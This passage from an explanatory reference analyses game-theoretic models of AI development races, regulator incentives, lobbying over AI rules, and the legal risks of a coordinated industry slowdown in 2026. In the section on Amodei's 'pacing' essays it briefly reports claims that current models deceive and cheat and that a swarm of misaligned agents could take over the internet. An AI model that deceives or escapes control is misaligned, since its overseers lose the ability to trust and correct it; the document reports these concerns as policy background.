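If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table uses this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, keeping μ at 1.5.

| Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
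|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

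In this model, information increases the risk because a team that knows a competitor is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But each team chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to what the others do, so the result is weaker evidence against laws that make developers disclose what their AI systems can do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant rate. If the leading company's capability exceeds the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low enough, both race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can hold each other to a safer pace without government involvement. At risk levels in between,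 either outcome is possible.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A company that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts, so it has more to gain by breaking the truce. Disclosure would help these companies slow down, although it would make the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* less careful. Frontier developers release new systems every few months and respond to one another, so the newer model is a better guide to disclosure laws than *Racing to the Precipice*. However, it includes only two companies, and they can't speed up safety research.

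Neither model contains a law, but one is easy to add to the older model. If a regulator required the two uninformed teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, both would choose exactly 0.9 and the risk would fall from 25 to 10 per cent. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.375 to 0.45, so both would want the rule, although the model can't show whether they would get it.

### When inspections leave developers worse off

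*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a simple form of regulation. Two developers race through a series of rounds, sharing some revenue in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe developer skips them and moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. It also loses a round's revenue if an inspector catches it in that round.

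This model uses evolutionary game theory. Its 100 developers race repeatedly, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well. None of them calculates a best strategy. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy what their competitor did in the previous round.

The results depend heavily on the length of the race. In the main examples, the prize is 10,000, revenue is 4 a round, precautions cost 1 a round, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so revenue hardly matters. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 a round, so revenue is nearly all that matters. The table applies the model's payoff formulas to developers who are always safe or always unsafe. It leaves out revenue and precautions in the short race and the prize in the long one.

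| Average payoff per round | Short race, 60% disaster risk | Long race, 20% risk, no inspections | Long race, 20% risk, half of unsafe rounds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two safe developers | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of two unsafe developers | 30 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Safe developer facing an unsafe one | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer facing a safe one | 60 | 1.92 | 0.96 |

In the short race, both developers would earn more if both were safe, but each earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does. Han and colleagues call this a dilemma zone and argue that regulation is needed there. If s is the speed of an unsafe developer, the zone covers disaster risks between these two limits:

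1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

At 1.5 times the safe speed, the lower limit is 33 per cent and the upper limit is 78 per cent. Above the upper limit, developers learn to be safe without a regulator. Below the lower limit, both developers do better by being unsafe, so a rule that forced them to be safe would cost them money.

Neither limit depends on how often the inspector catches unsafe developers, because a developer who is caught loses only one round's revenue, which is small compared with the prize. Inspections would change behavior in a short race only if the penalty were much larger. New York's fines would likewise matter little to a developer with billions in revenue.

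Inspections matter in the long race, but they can leave developers worse off. With a 20 per cent risk of disaster and no inspections, unsafe behaviour spreads and developers' payoffs average 1.6 a round. If the inspector catches half the unsafe rounds, safety becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does, partly because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its competitor is caught. Everyone then becomes safe, and the average payoff falls to 1. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator may need to encourage risk-taking in such a race.

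That conclusion depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hurt the other developers, but no disaster in their models hurts anyone outside the race. The result is a reasonable warning about inspecting products whose failures mostly hurt their makers, but it is poor evidence against regulating models that could kill people with no stake in the race.

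Two experimental papers use a shorter version of this race without inspections. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one in five chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what two companies would do if each had to choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. Two safe companies expect to earn 59 each, while an unsafe company facing a safe one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Both being safe is an equilibrium only if the risk of disaster is at least 51.5 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both being unsafe is also an equilibrium, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A rule might work in that range just by assuring each company that the other will comply.

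### Regulators who may not do their job

In Han's model, the inspector catches unsafe companies at a fixed rate chosen by the researchers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) replaces the inspector with private regulators who decide how hard to work, to test Clark and Hadfield's proposal for licensed private regulators. In the main example, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and a low-quality one never does, but the high-quality regulator earns one unit less. Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe. A regulator slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

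Bova and colleagues compare two ways a government outside the race could try to make high-quality regulation profitable for regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows what a regulator earns in the main example, where each payment is 1.2.

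| How the companies behave | Bounty: high / low quality | Vigilant payment: high / low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Always safe | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |

The bounty fails because companies become safe while a good regulator is watching. The regulator then catches no one, earns nothing and stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant payment avoids this when companies adjust to the regulator, since the better regulator earns 0.2 and the worse one earns nothing. But if companies happen to be safe all the time, regulators earn more by doing nothing, which is one reason the model never settles permanently on good regulation.

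Bova and colleagues also modelled a government that inspects companies itself and always makes a full effort. Its inspections remove the dilemma zone, but they also slow companies in cases where the risk is worth taking under the model's assumptions. Private regulators slow companies less in those cases because they give up where they can't deter anyone. Over-regulation becomes a much smaller worry if disasters hurt outsiders and that harm is as large as 20 per cent of the benefit society gets from having new AI sooner.

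Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added users to the model. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Whether or not regulators enforce the rules, they receive funding when users adopt AI. Enforcement costs money, so in the basic version every regulator does better by not enforcing the rules. Harsher punishment for developers has no effect because regulators don't impose it.

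Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only for a while. If x is the share of users who trust AI and y the share of developers who comply, a regulator's gain from enforcing is:

x × (1 − y) × (reward − cost of punishing) − cost of enforcing

In one example, a regulator gains 1.5, after the cost of punishing, for catching a developer who breaks the rules, and enforcing costs the regulator 0.5. If all users trust AI, enforcing pays only while more than a third of developers break the rules. Complying costs a developer 0.5 and the penalty for being caught is 1.5, so complying pays only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Regulators enforce less once most developers comply, developers then start to break the rules, regulators start enforcing again, and the cycle repeats.

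Users can break the cycle by refusing AI systems whose regulator has a bad reputation. A regulator would then lose its funding, worth 4 in the example, if it stopped enforcing, so it keeps enforcing even when every developer complies. This fails if enforcing costs 5. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier models, since evaluators need expensive computing power and compete with the developers for staff. Users also have to know which regulators are good. That would be difficult in California, where auditors give their reports to the companies they audited.

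### Compute prices, minimum standards and speed

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the price of compute instead of a penalty. In its model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. More performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make safety harder to achieve. An outside "principal", which could be a government or a cloud company, sets the price.

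The effect of making compute more expensive for everyone depends on three parameters. Let α measure how fast safety improves with compute, β how fast performance does, and θ how much each gain in performance reduces safety. If the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when:

θ > α / β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, and a lower compute price leads a developer to double the compute it uses for each purpose. The odds then worsen to about 2.8 to 1 if θ is 2, but improve to about 4.8 to 1 if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so a government can't tell from the model whether to raise the price.

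In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster as small as the funder likes. The other developers fall so far behind that the favoured one can stop worrying about speed and spend its subsidised compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, as can subsidising a developer that is only slightly more concerned about safety than its competitors. The model doesn't count what customers would lose without competition, and it doesn't let developers enter or leave.

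*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other companies that build products on it. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the provider or for the finished products. As the provider invests more in safety, the other companies invest less, until they spend nothing on it. A minimum for finished products doesn't reduce anyone's investment, and it has no effect if it is below the level the companies already choose. A rule that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market.

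*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines a limit on how fast developers advance AI. In its model, three developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, they reach the end in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits that share, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

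Rules that don't limit speed reduce the risk of catastrophe much less. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 per cent. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord's audits could lower the risk somewhat, but the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from going faster.

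Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore doesn't predict how fast real developers will go. The common rule is also extremely strict, because Gan's formula for the length of the race implies that developers would have to cut capability research from 50 per cent of their compute to about 0.06 per cent, although their total compute would keep growing.

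The rule is, in effect, the one the three developers would choose if they could bind one another. It maximises their joint payoff and ignores customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it is not the rule Gan thinks would be best for society. On Gan's numbers, developers acting purely in their own interest could want a much stricter law than any now in force.

### Are the rules really fixed?

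The models treat rules in quite different ways.

| Model | Rule or penalty | Who sets it | Can a developer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None | Nobody | There is no rule to change |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No law; companies may restrain each other | The companies, by their conduct | Yes, by breaking the truce |
| Han and colleagues | Chance of being caught and losing a round's revenue | The researchers | No |
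| Jensen and colleagues | Price of compute, or a subsidy | An outside principal | No |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Minimum safety level | An outside regulator | No, but a provider can leave |
| Gan | Common limit on capability research | A coordinator acting for all developers | No |
| Bova and colleagues | Chance of being caught and slowed down | The government sets payments; regulators choose their effort | Only indirectly, by affecting what regulators earn |
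| Alalawi and colleagues | Penalty for unsafe AI | The researchers set the penalty; regulators decide whether to enforce it | Only indirectly, by complying or not |

The criticism that race models assume fixed rules is correct as far as lawmaking is concerned. No developer in any of these models can lobby a legislature, help write a safety standard, fund a candidate or move its business to a state with more favorable rules. Alalawi and colleagues suggest future research on relocation and on competition between groups of countries that regulate differently.

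As a general description, though, the criticism that these models assume fixed rules is too simple. *Racing to the Precipice* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* contain no laws, so they can't assume fixed ones. Han and Jensen and their colleagues do include rules, in order to vary them. Those rules are better described as set from outside than as fixed, because a developer must take the chance of being caught or the price of compute as given, while the researchers try many values and compare the results.

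The criticism is weakest for the two models with regulators who respond to incentives. In these models, the written penalty is fixed, but the chance of facing it depends on what everyone else does. Developers can therefore weaken enforcement without speaking to any officials. In Bova's model, they do this by behaving well whenever a good regulator is watching, so a regulator paid by bounty has nothing to earn.

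Bova and colleagues don't model lobbying, and they acknowledge leaving out regulatory capture. They warn that companies might find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems, and that these rewards could outweigh anything the government offers. In their example, the prize is worth 100 a round and the government pays regulators 1.2. If both figures are in the same units, a company could outbid the government with a small fraction of the prize.

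The problem is clearer in Gan's treatment of the White House accord, which takes the accord as given and models how developers would respond. But the developers that signed the accord could have refused, and it may lack a limit on speed because they would not have signed one that included it. Gan can still be right that the accord would not slow the race, but the model can't explain the accord's terms.

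### Why researchers hold a rule still

To measure a rule's effect, a researcher has to hold the rule fixed while developers respond to it. Han and colleagues set the inspection rate themselves, so they could show that inspections make little difference in a short race. If developers had also been lobbying to lower that rate, it would have been much harder to tell whether the inspections had failed or the lobbying had succeeded. The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat also held its rules fixed, and its results are useful even though factories elsewhere might have lobbied against such rules.

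Adding lobbying to a model would also require an assumption about how well it works. The evidence for any particular estimate is thin, and in the Manhattan primary the group that spent more lost. A model built on a bad guess about political influence could be less reliable than one that leaves lobbying out, as long as readers know about the omission.

New York rewrote its frontier AI law within nine months, half the length of the race in Gan's main example. This counts against a weaker defence of assuming fixed rules, that laws change too slowly for developers to need to account for changes during a race.

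Holding rules fixed becomes a flaw when someone uses a model's results to recommend a policy. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely. But if a government announced such a subsidy, every developer that wanted it would start lobbying. The subsidy might go to the developer with the best political connections, and it might end up too small to put the others out of the race. In the same model, a subsidy that is the wrong size or goes to the wrong developer makes a disaster more likely.

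## What happens in a race when developers can change the rules

A developer that can lobby competes first over what the rule will be, then under the rule that results. Most race models start with the second contest, so the game below adds the first. The game was made for this reference and its payoffs are invented, so it can show how the incentives interact but not how strong they are in practice.

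### A game in two stages

Two developers, A and B, lobby a legislature over a rule. Once they know the result, each chooses to be careful or fast. With no rule, they earn these amounts (A's first):

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A is fast | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer can't value a rule until it knows how both developers would behave under it, so the analysis starts with the second stage. If B is careful, A earns 5 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by being fast in either case, and the same is true of B. Both are therefore fast and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful.

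Suppose the law fines any fast developer an amount f. Against a careful rival, being fast earns 5 − f and being careful earns 3, so being careful is better if f is more than 2. Against a fast rival, being fast earns 2 − f and being careful earns 1, so being careful is better if f is more than 1. A fine above 2 therefore makes both developers careful, so they earn 3 each and neither pays the fine.

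Under a weaker penalty of f = 1.5, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. One goes fast and earns 3.5 after the penalty, while the other stays careful and earns 1, and neither can gain by switching. A penalty below 1 costs both developers money without changing their behaviour.

Both developers can work all this out in advance, so they know what each rule is worth when they lobby.

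| Rule | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty above 2 on both | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty above 2 on B only | 5 | 1 |

A penalty on both developers is worth 1 to A, because it would raise A's payoff from 2 to 3. A penalty on B alone is worth 3 to A, because B would then be careful while A raced and earned 5. If A got that rule, extending it to A would be worth 2 to B, but repealing it would be worth only 1. A developer that a rule singles out therefore has more reason to demand that the rule cover everyone than to demand its repeal. Keeping the exemption is worth 2 to A, so the two would fight about equally hard over it.

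An even-handed rule is also at a disadvantage in the lobbying stage, because both developers benefit from it whoever pays for the campaign. If the campaign costs 1.5, neither will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 2. A developer would, however, pay that much alone for a one-sided rule in its own favour. Lobbying by individual companies will therefore lean towards one-sided rules unless the companies can share the cost, as they can through a trade association.

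If each developer tries to get a rule that binds only the other, both may regret it. Suppose the legislature favours whichever spends more, and neither gets its money back. The winner earns 5 and the loser earns 1. In the standard solution to this kind of contest, each side spends an average of 2, half the difference between winning and losing. Each earns an average of 3 before that spending, so it is left with 1. Both would have done better with no rule, and much better if they had asked together for one that bound them both.

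None of these payoffs includes harm to outsiders. If each fast developer does an amount of harm h to outsiders, the total is 2h with no rule, h with the one-sided rule and zero with the even-handed one. So the rule A bought to hold B back still halves the harm to the public. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture.

### When careful developers can still be sued

The penalty in the game could be liability. A fast developer causes more accidents and pays more in damages, and if the difference is more than 2, both developers will be careful. But careful developers also get sued, and they have to pay lawyers and courts sometimes get a case wrong. Let L be what liability costs a careful developer. With liability in force, each developer earns 3 − L.

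A law that shielded both from liability would save them that cost. It would also remove their reason to be careful, so they would race and earn 2 each. They prefer the shield if:

3 − L < 2, which means L > 1

If L is 1.5, for example, each developer earns 1.5 under liability and 2 under the shield, so each would pay up to 0.5 for the shield. Neither wants the race, which is a side effect of avoiding legal bills. Accidents become more common, and nobody compensates the victims.

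A shield that covered only careful developers would be better for everyone in the game. Both developers would stay careful and earn 3, so each would pay up to 1.5 for it, three times what the blanket shield is worth. A developer might still ask for the blanket version if proving its care would cost more than 1, or if it did not intend to be very careful. How hard the condition is to meet matters more than whether the law has one. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed required a published plan but set no minimum standard of care, so it was close to a blanket shield.

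### Economists' models of political influence

Economists have studied companies that influence policy for decades, mostly in trade and environmental law. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) is the best-known model. In it, each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute in return for each possible set of tariffs. The government then chooses the set that gives it the highest value of:

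contributions + a × W

Here W is the welfare of the whole population, and a is the weight the government puts on welfare compared with money. Organised industries get protection at the expense of everyone else. But if everyone belongs to some lobby, the lobbies cancel one another out and the government chooses free trade, although the lobbies all still pay it.

The same reasoning applies to the two-stage game if W is the developers' earnings minus the harm to outsiders. Suppose only A lobbies. It will offer up to 2 more for a penalty on B alone than for a penalty on both. Penalizing only B leaves one fast developer, which makes the government worse off by a × h, so A gets the rule it wants if a × h is less than 2. If B lobbies too, it will offer 2 for a penalty on both. The two offers then cancel out, and the government penalizes both developers even if the harm to outsiders is small.

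That is a reason for legislators to hear from competing developers instead of only the leader. Hearing from competitors does not protect legislators on liability, where both developers want the same shield and future victims have no lobby because they don't yet know who they are. Real developers have not always agreed on liability, though. Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill.

Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American trade barriers in 1999 and estimated that the government gave welfare dozens of times more weight than contributions. If that held for AI law, A could buy a one-sided rule only where the harm was very small. But AI developers also supply officials with expertise, and an official who gets most of his information about h from A may underestimate h even if he takes no money.

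Vincenzo Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008) explains how a company can influence a government without making political contributions. The government doesn't know how much a precaution costs. A company that can take it cheaply does so before any law requires it. The government concludes that the precaution is affordable and makes it compulsory. The company gains because its competitors find compliance more expensive.

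In the two-stage game, a developer can gain this way even if it has no cost advantage. Suppose the payoffs repeat every year and both developers are racing. If A alone becomes careful, its earnings fall from 2 to 1. If the legislature responds a year later with a penalty on both, A earns 3 a year and recovers its loss in the law's first year. If the chance of a response is only one in four, the law would have to last more than four years to make the gamble worthwhile. B earns 5 while A holds back, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the law. A developer that exceeds the legal standard and then asks for a stricter one may therefore want to burden its rival or just to stop racing, and its conduct looks the same in both cases.

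*Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022), by Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya, models how market power and political power affect each other over time. A company with a larger market share can obtain more favourable policy, which increases its share further. The two-stage game shows how this cycle could begin. After a year in which the rule binds only B, A has earned 5 and B has earned 1. Extending the rule to A is worth 2 to B, but B can't pay for that out of earnings of 1. Unless investors lend B the rest, A keeps its exemption.

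Callander and colleagues found that the feedback has limits, because a company that becomes too dominant no longer shares the policymaker's interests. That split can make the market less efficient and doesn't necessarily benefit consumers. For AI, the weak point in the argument is the assumption that B, the lagging company, is poor. Frontier developers that lag behind can raise billions of dollars from investors or a parent company, and several already outspend the leaders on lobbying.

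### What the game leaves out

A national law does not bind developers in other countries. Suppose A and B are American, the law makes both careful, and a Chinese developer keeps racing. If it is close enough to overtake them, A and B are each in the position of a careful developer facing a fast one and earn 1. They would have earned 2 without the law, so each would now pay up to 1 to prevent a rule it would otherwise have paid 1 to get. If p is the chance that the foreign developer is that close, the law gives each American developer an expected payoff of:

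3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 3 − 2p

That is more than 2 when p is below one half. Anything that holds the foreign developer back makes a domestic speed limit more attractive to the companies it would bind. This may be why Anthropic asks for stricter chip controls together with a slowdown.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension in that combination. It describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which a leader and a laggard each decide whether to pause. In Subversion, one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. By the newspaper's account, increasing the laggard's fear of a catastrophe ends this outcome, but reducing its supply of chips does not. Export controls might give the Americans more time, but persuading Chinese developers that the danger is real would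 be a better foundation for an agreement.

The game also treats A and B as equals for ever, while real developers overtake one another. Consider a rule that exempts whichever developer is ahead, for instance by sparing models already on sale. A developer that expects to lead for a share q of the time can expect:

5 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

This beats the 3 it would get from an even-handed rule only if q is more than one half. R Street's count of five or six companies taking turns in the lead suggests that few of them could be that confident. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, those two have more reason than before to want rules that favour whoever is ahead. OpenAI's reversals on licensing since 2023 show how much a company's stated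 position can change in three years, although its lead was not the only thing that changed in that time.

Real legislators have aims of their own, unlike those in the game, who only sell rules. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In the game, developers have a reason to seek regulation, since the even-handed penalty raises both their earnings. But Trump rejected the slowdown because he thought that "whoever wins AI wins".

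The Democrats who take over Congress in January have different aims. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. That should lead legislators to give more weight to public welfare. Some motives have little to do with AI or donations. Incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. A dispute like this could delay a developer by months, even one with a good argument and a large budget.

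### The requests to be bound together

In 2026 some developers publicly asked for the even-handed rule. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. Dario Amodei signed it, as did several chief scientists and company co-founders. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

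The last objection is the weakest. In the game, if one developer becomes careful alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 1 and its rival's rises to 5. So a developer can sincerely want a law that slows everyone and still race until one passes. This doesn't justify racing, and a developer that thought its own model might cause a catastrophe could not use its competitors as an excuse.

Amodei made a more detailed proposal on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. He said the extra time would be useful now, as it would not have been in 2023, because current models can deceive and cheat and researchers can study how they do it. His plan has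 three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a self-imposed restriction gives Anthropic an advantage only when the state extends it to others. Denicolò's model describes the same strategy. But OpenAI promised to match the commitment straight away, which suggests that embedded evaluators would not raise its costs much more than Anthropic's. Musk replied "Dario is right", which, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier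 Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, endorsed no particular policy.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the better objection that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when it asked everyone to slow down. Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on what the law limits. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a follower's scores 80. If the law sets a ceiling of 100 that rises by 10 a year, a follower that improves by 20 a year catches up in two years. If the law instead limits every developer to an improvement of 10 a year, the follower stays 20 points behind for as long as the law lasts.

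In his September essay, Amodei calls for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which is closer to the second kind, and says pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader could write that sincerely, but the arrangement would still suit the leader, and a legislature worried about competition could choose the ceiling.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. According to the outline in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it in-house, and the government could block training as well as release. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the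 first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but outsiders can't tell how much, or whether the model would have been ready on time without the delay.

Two positions in Amodei's essay differ from what the game predicts for a developer that cares only about its earnings. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". He also wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed. Anthropic's draft bill from six weeks earlier would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Amodei may have listened to the draft's critics, or noticed that the new Congress was unlikely to pass it.

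Mowshowitz welcomed both positions but doubted that the principles would have much force. He was unsure how anyone could write a risk-assessment rule that a reluctant developer couldn't get around. He also reported that developers had promised embedded evaluators full access but had not given it, partly to protect trade secrets. This matters because a penalty in the game works only if someone can tell which developers have been fast.

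A speed limit on self-improvement would be especially hard to check. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the arms-control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could see more, so the speed limit depends on the first step of the plan and, abroad, on China letting evaluators in.

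Some critics also doubt that the evaluators would be neutral. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If evaluators were gentler with one developer, a rule that formally applied to everyone would in effect penalize only its rivals. Amodei's second essay would let government agencies do the testing or license others to do it, which addresses part of this concern. Assigning evaluators at random would address more of it.

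### Why a private slowdown is riskier than a law

Developers who want to slow down together could sign a contract instead of waiting for Congress. In the game, a contract that fined a developer more than 2 for going fast would work as well as a law. But in the United States it might be illegal under the Sherman Act, because a promise by competitors not to improve their products for a while looks very much like an agreement in restraint of trade.

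Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without weighing the benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, since the developers would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

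A safety motive might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agreed to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could reply that the engineers were protecting their fees and that an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought an AI product. That might persuade a court, but the companies would risk years of litigation to find out, and plaintiffs who win antitrust suits collect three times their losses.

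The legal risk depends on how much the developers promise one another. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failure still stops another's product.

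For a pause to work, developers would need firm commitments, a way to check on one another and a serious penalty for cheating, but a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that cheated might never have to pay the penalty. Pledges without penalties are legally safer, but in the game both developers still race.

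Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under the game's payoffs, it would not keep that promise, because a developer whose rival is careful gets 5 by speeding up and only 3 by being careful too. It would keep the promise if it feared a disaster so much that it valued racing alone at less than 3. If both developers felt that way, they would need to check on each other but would not need a penalty for speeding up.

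Developers may jointly ask Congress to impose the same slowdown because the law protects joint appeals to government. *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) shows where that protection stops. Lawyers in Washington, D.C. who defended poor clients for a fee set by the city agreed to take no new cases until the city raised it. The city gave in, and the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though its purpose was to change the law. The lawyers could lawfully have campaigned together for higher fees. By the same reasoning, AI developers would take a large risk if they jointly stopped work until Congress ordered a pause.

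Four consumers have already sued over the September statements. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They claim the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They have no internal documents and rely partly on Amodei's discussion of the need for an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one.

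The companies have a good answer to much of this. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Executives who publicly call for the industry to slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything, and their calls for legislation are protected. The private talks may be harder to explain. OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He said the talks needed no waiver, and they appear to have concerned safety cooperation rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

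By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Some smaller technology companies were also worried, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

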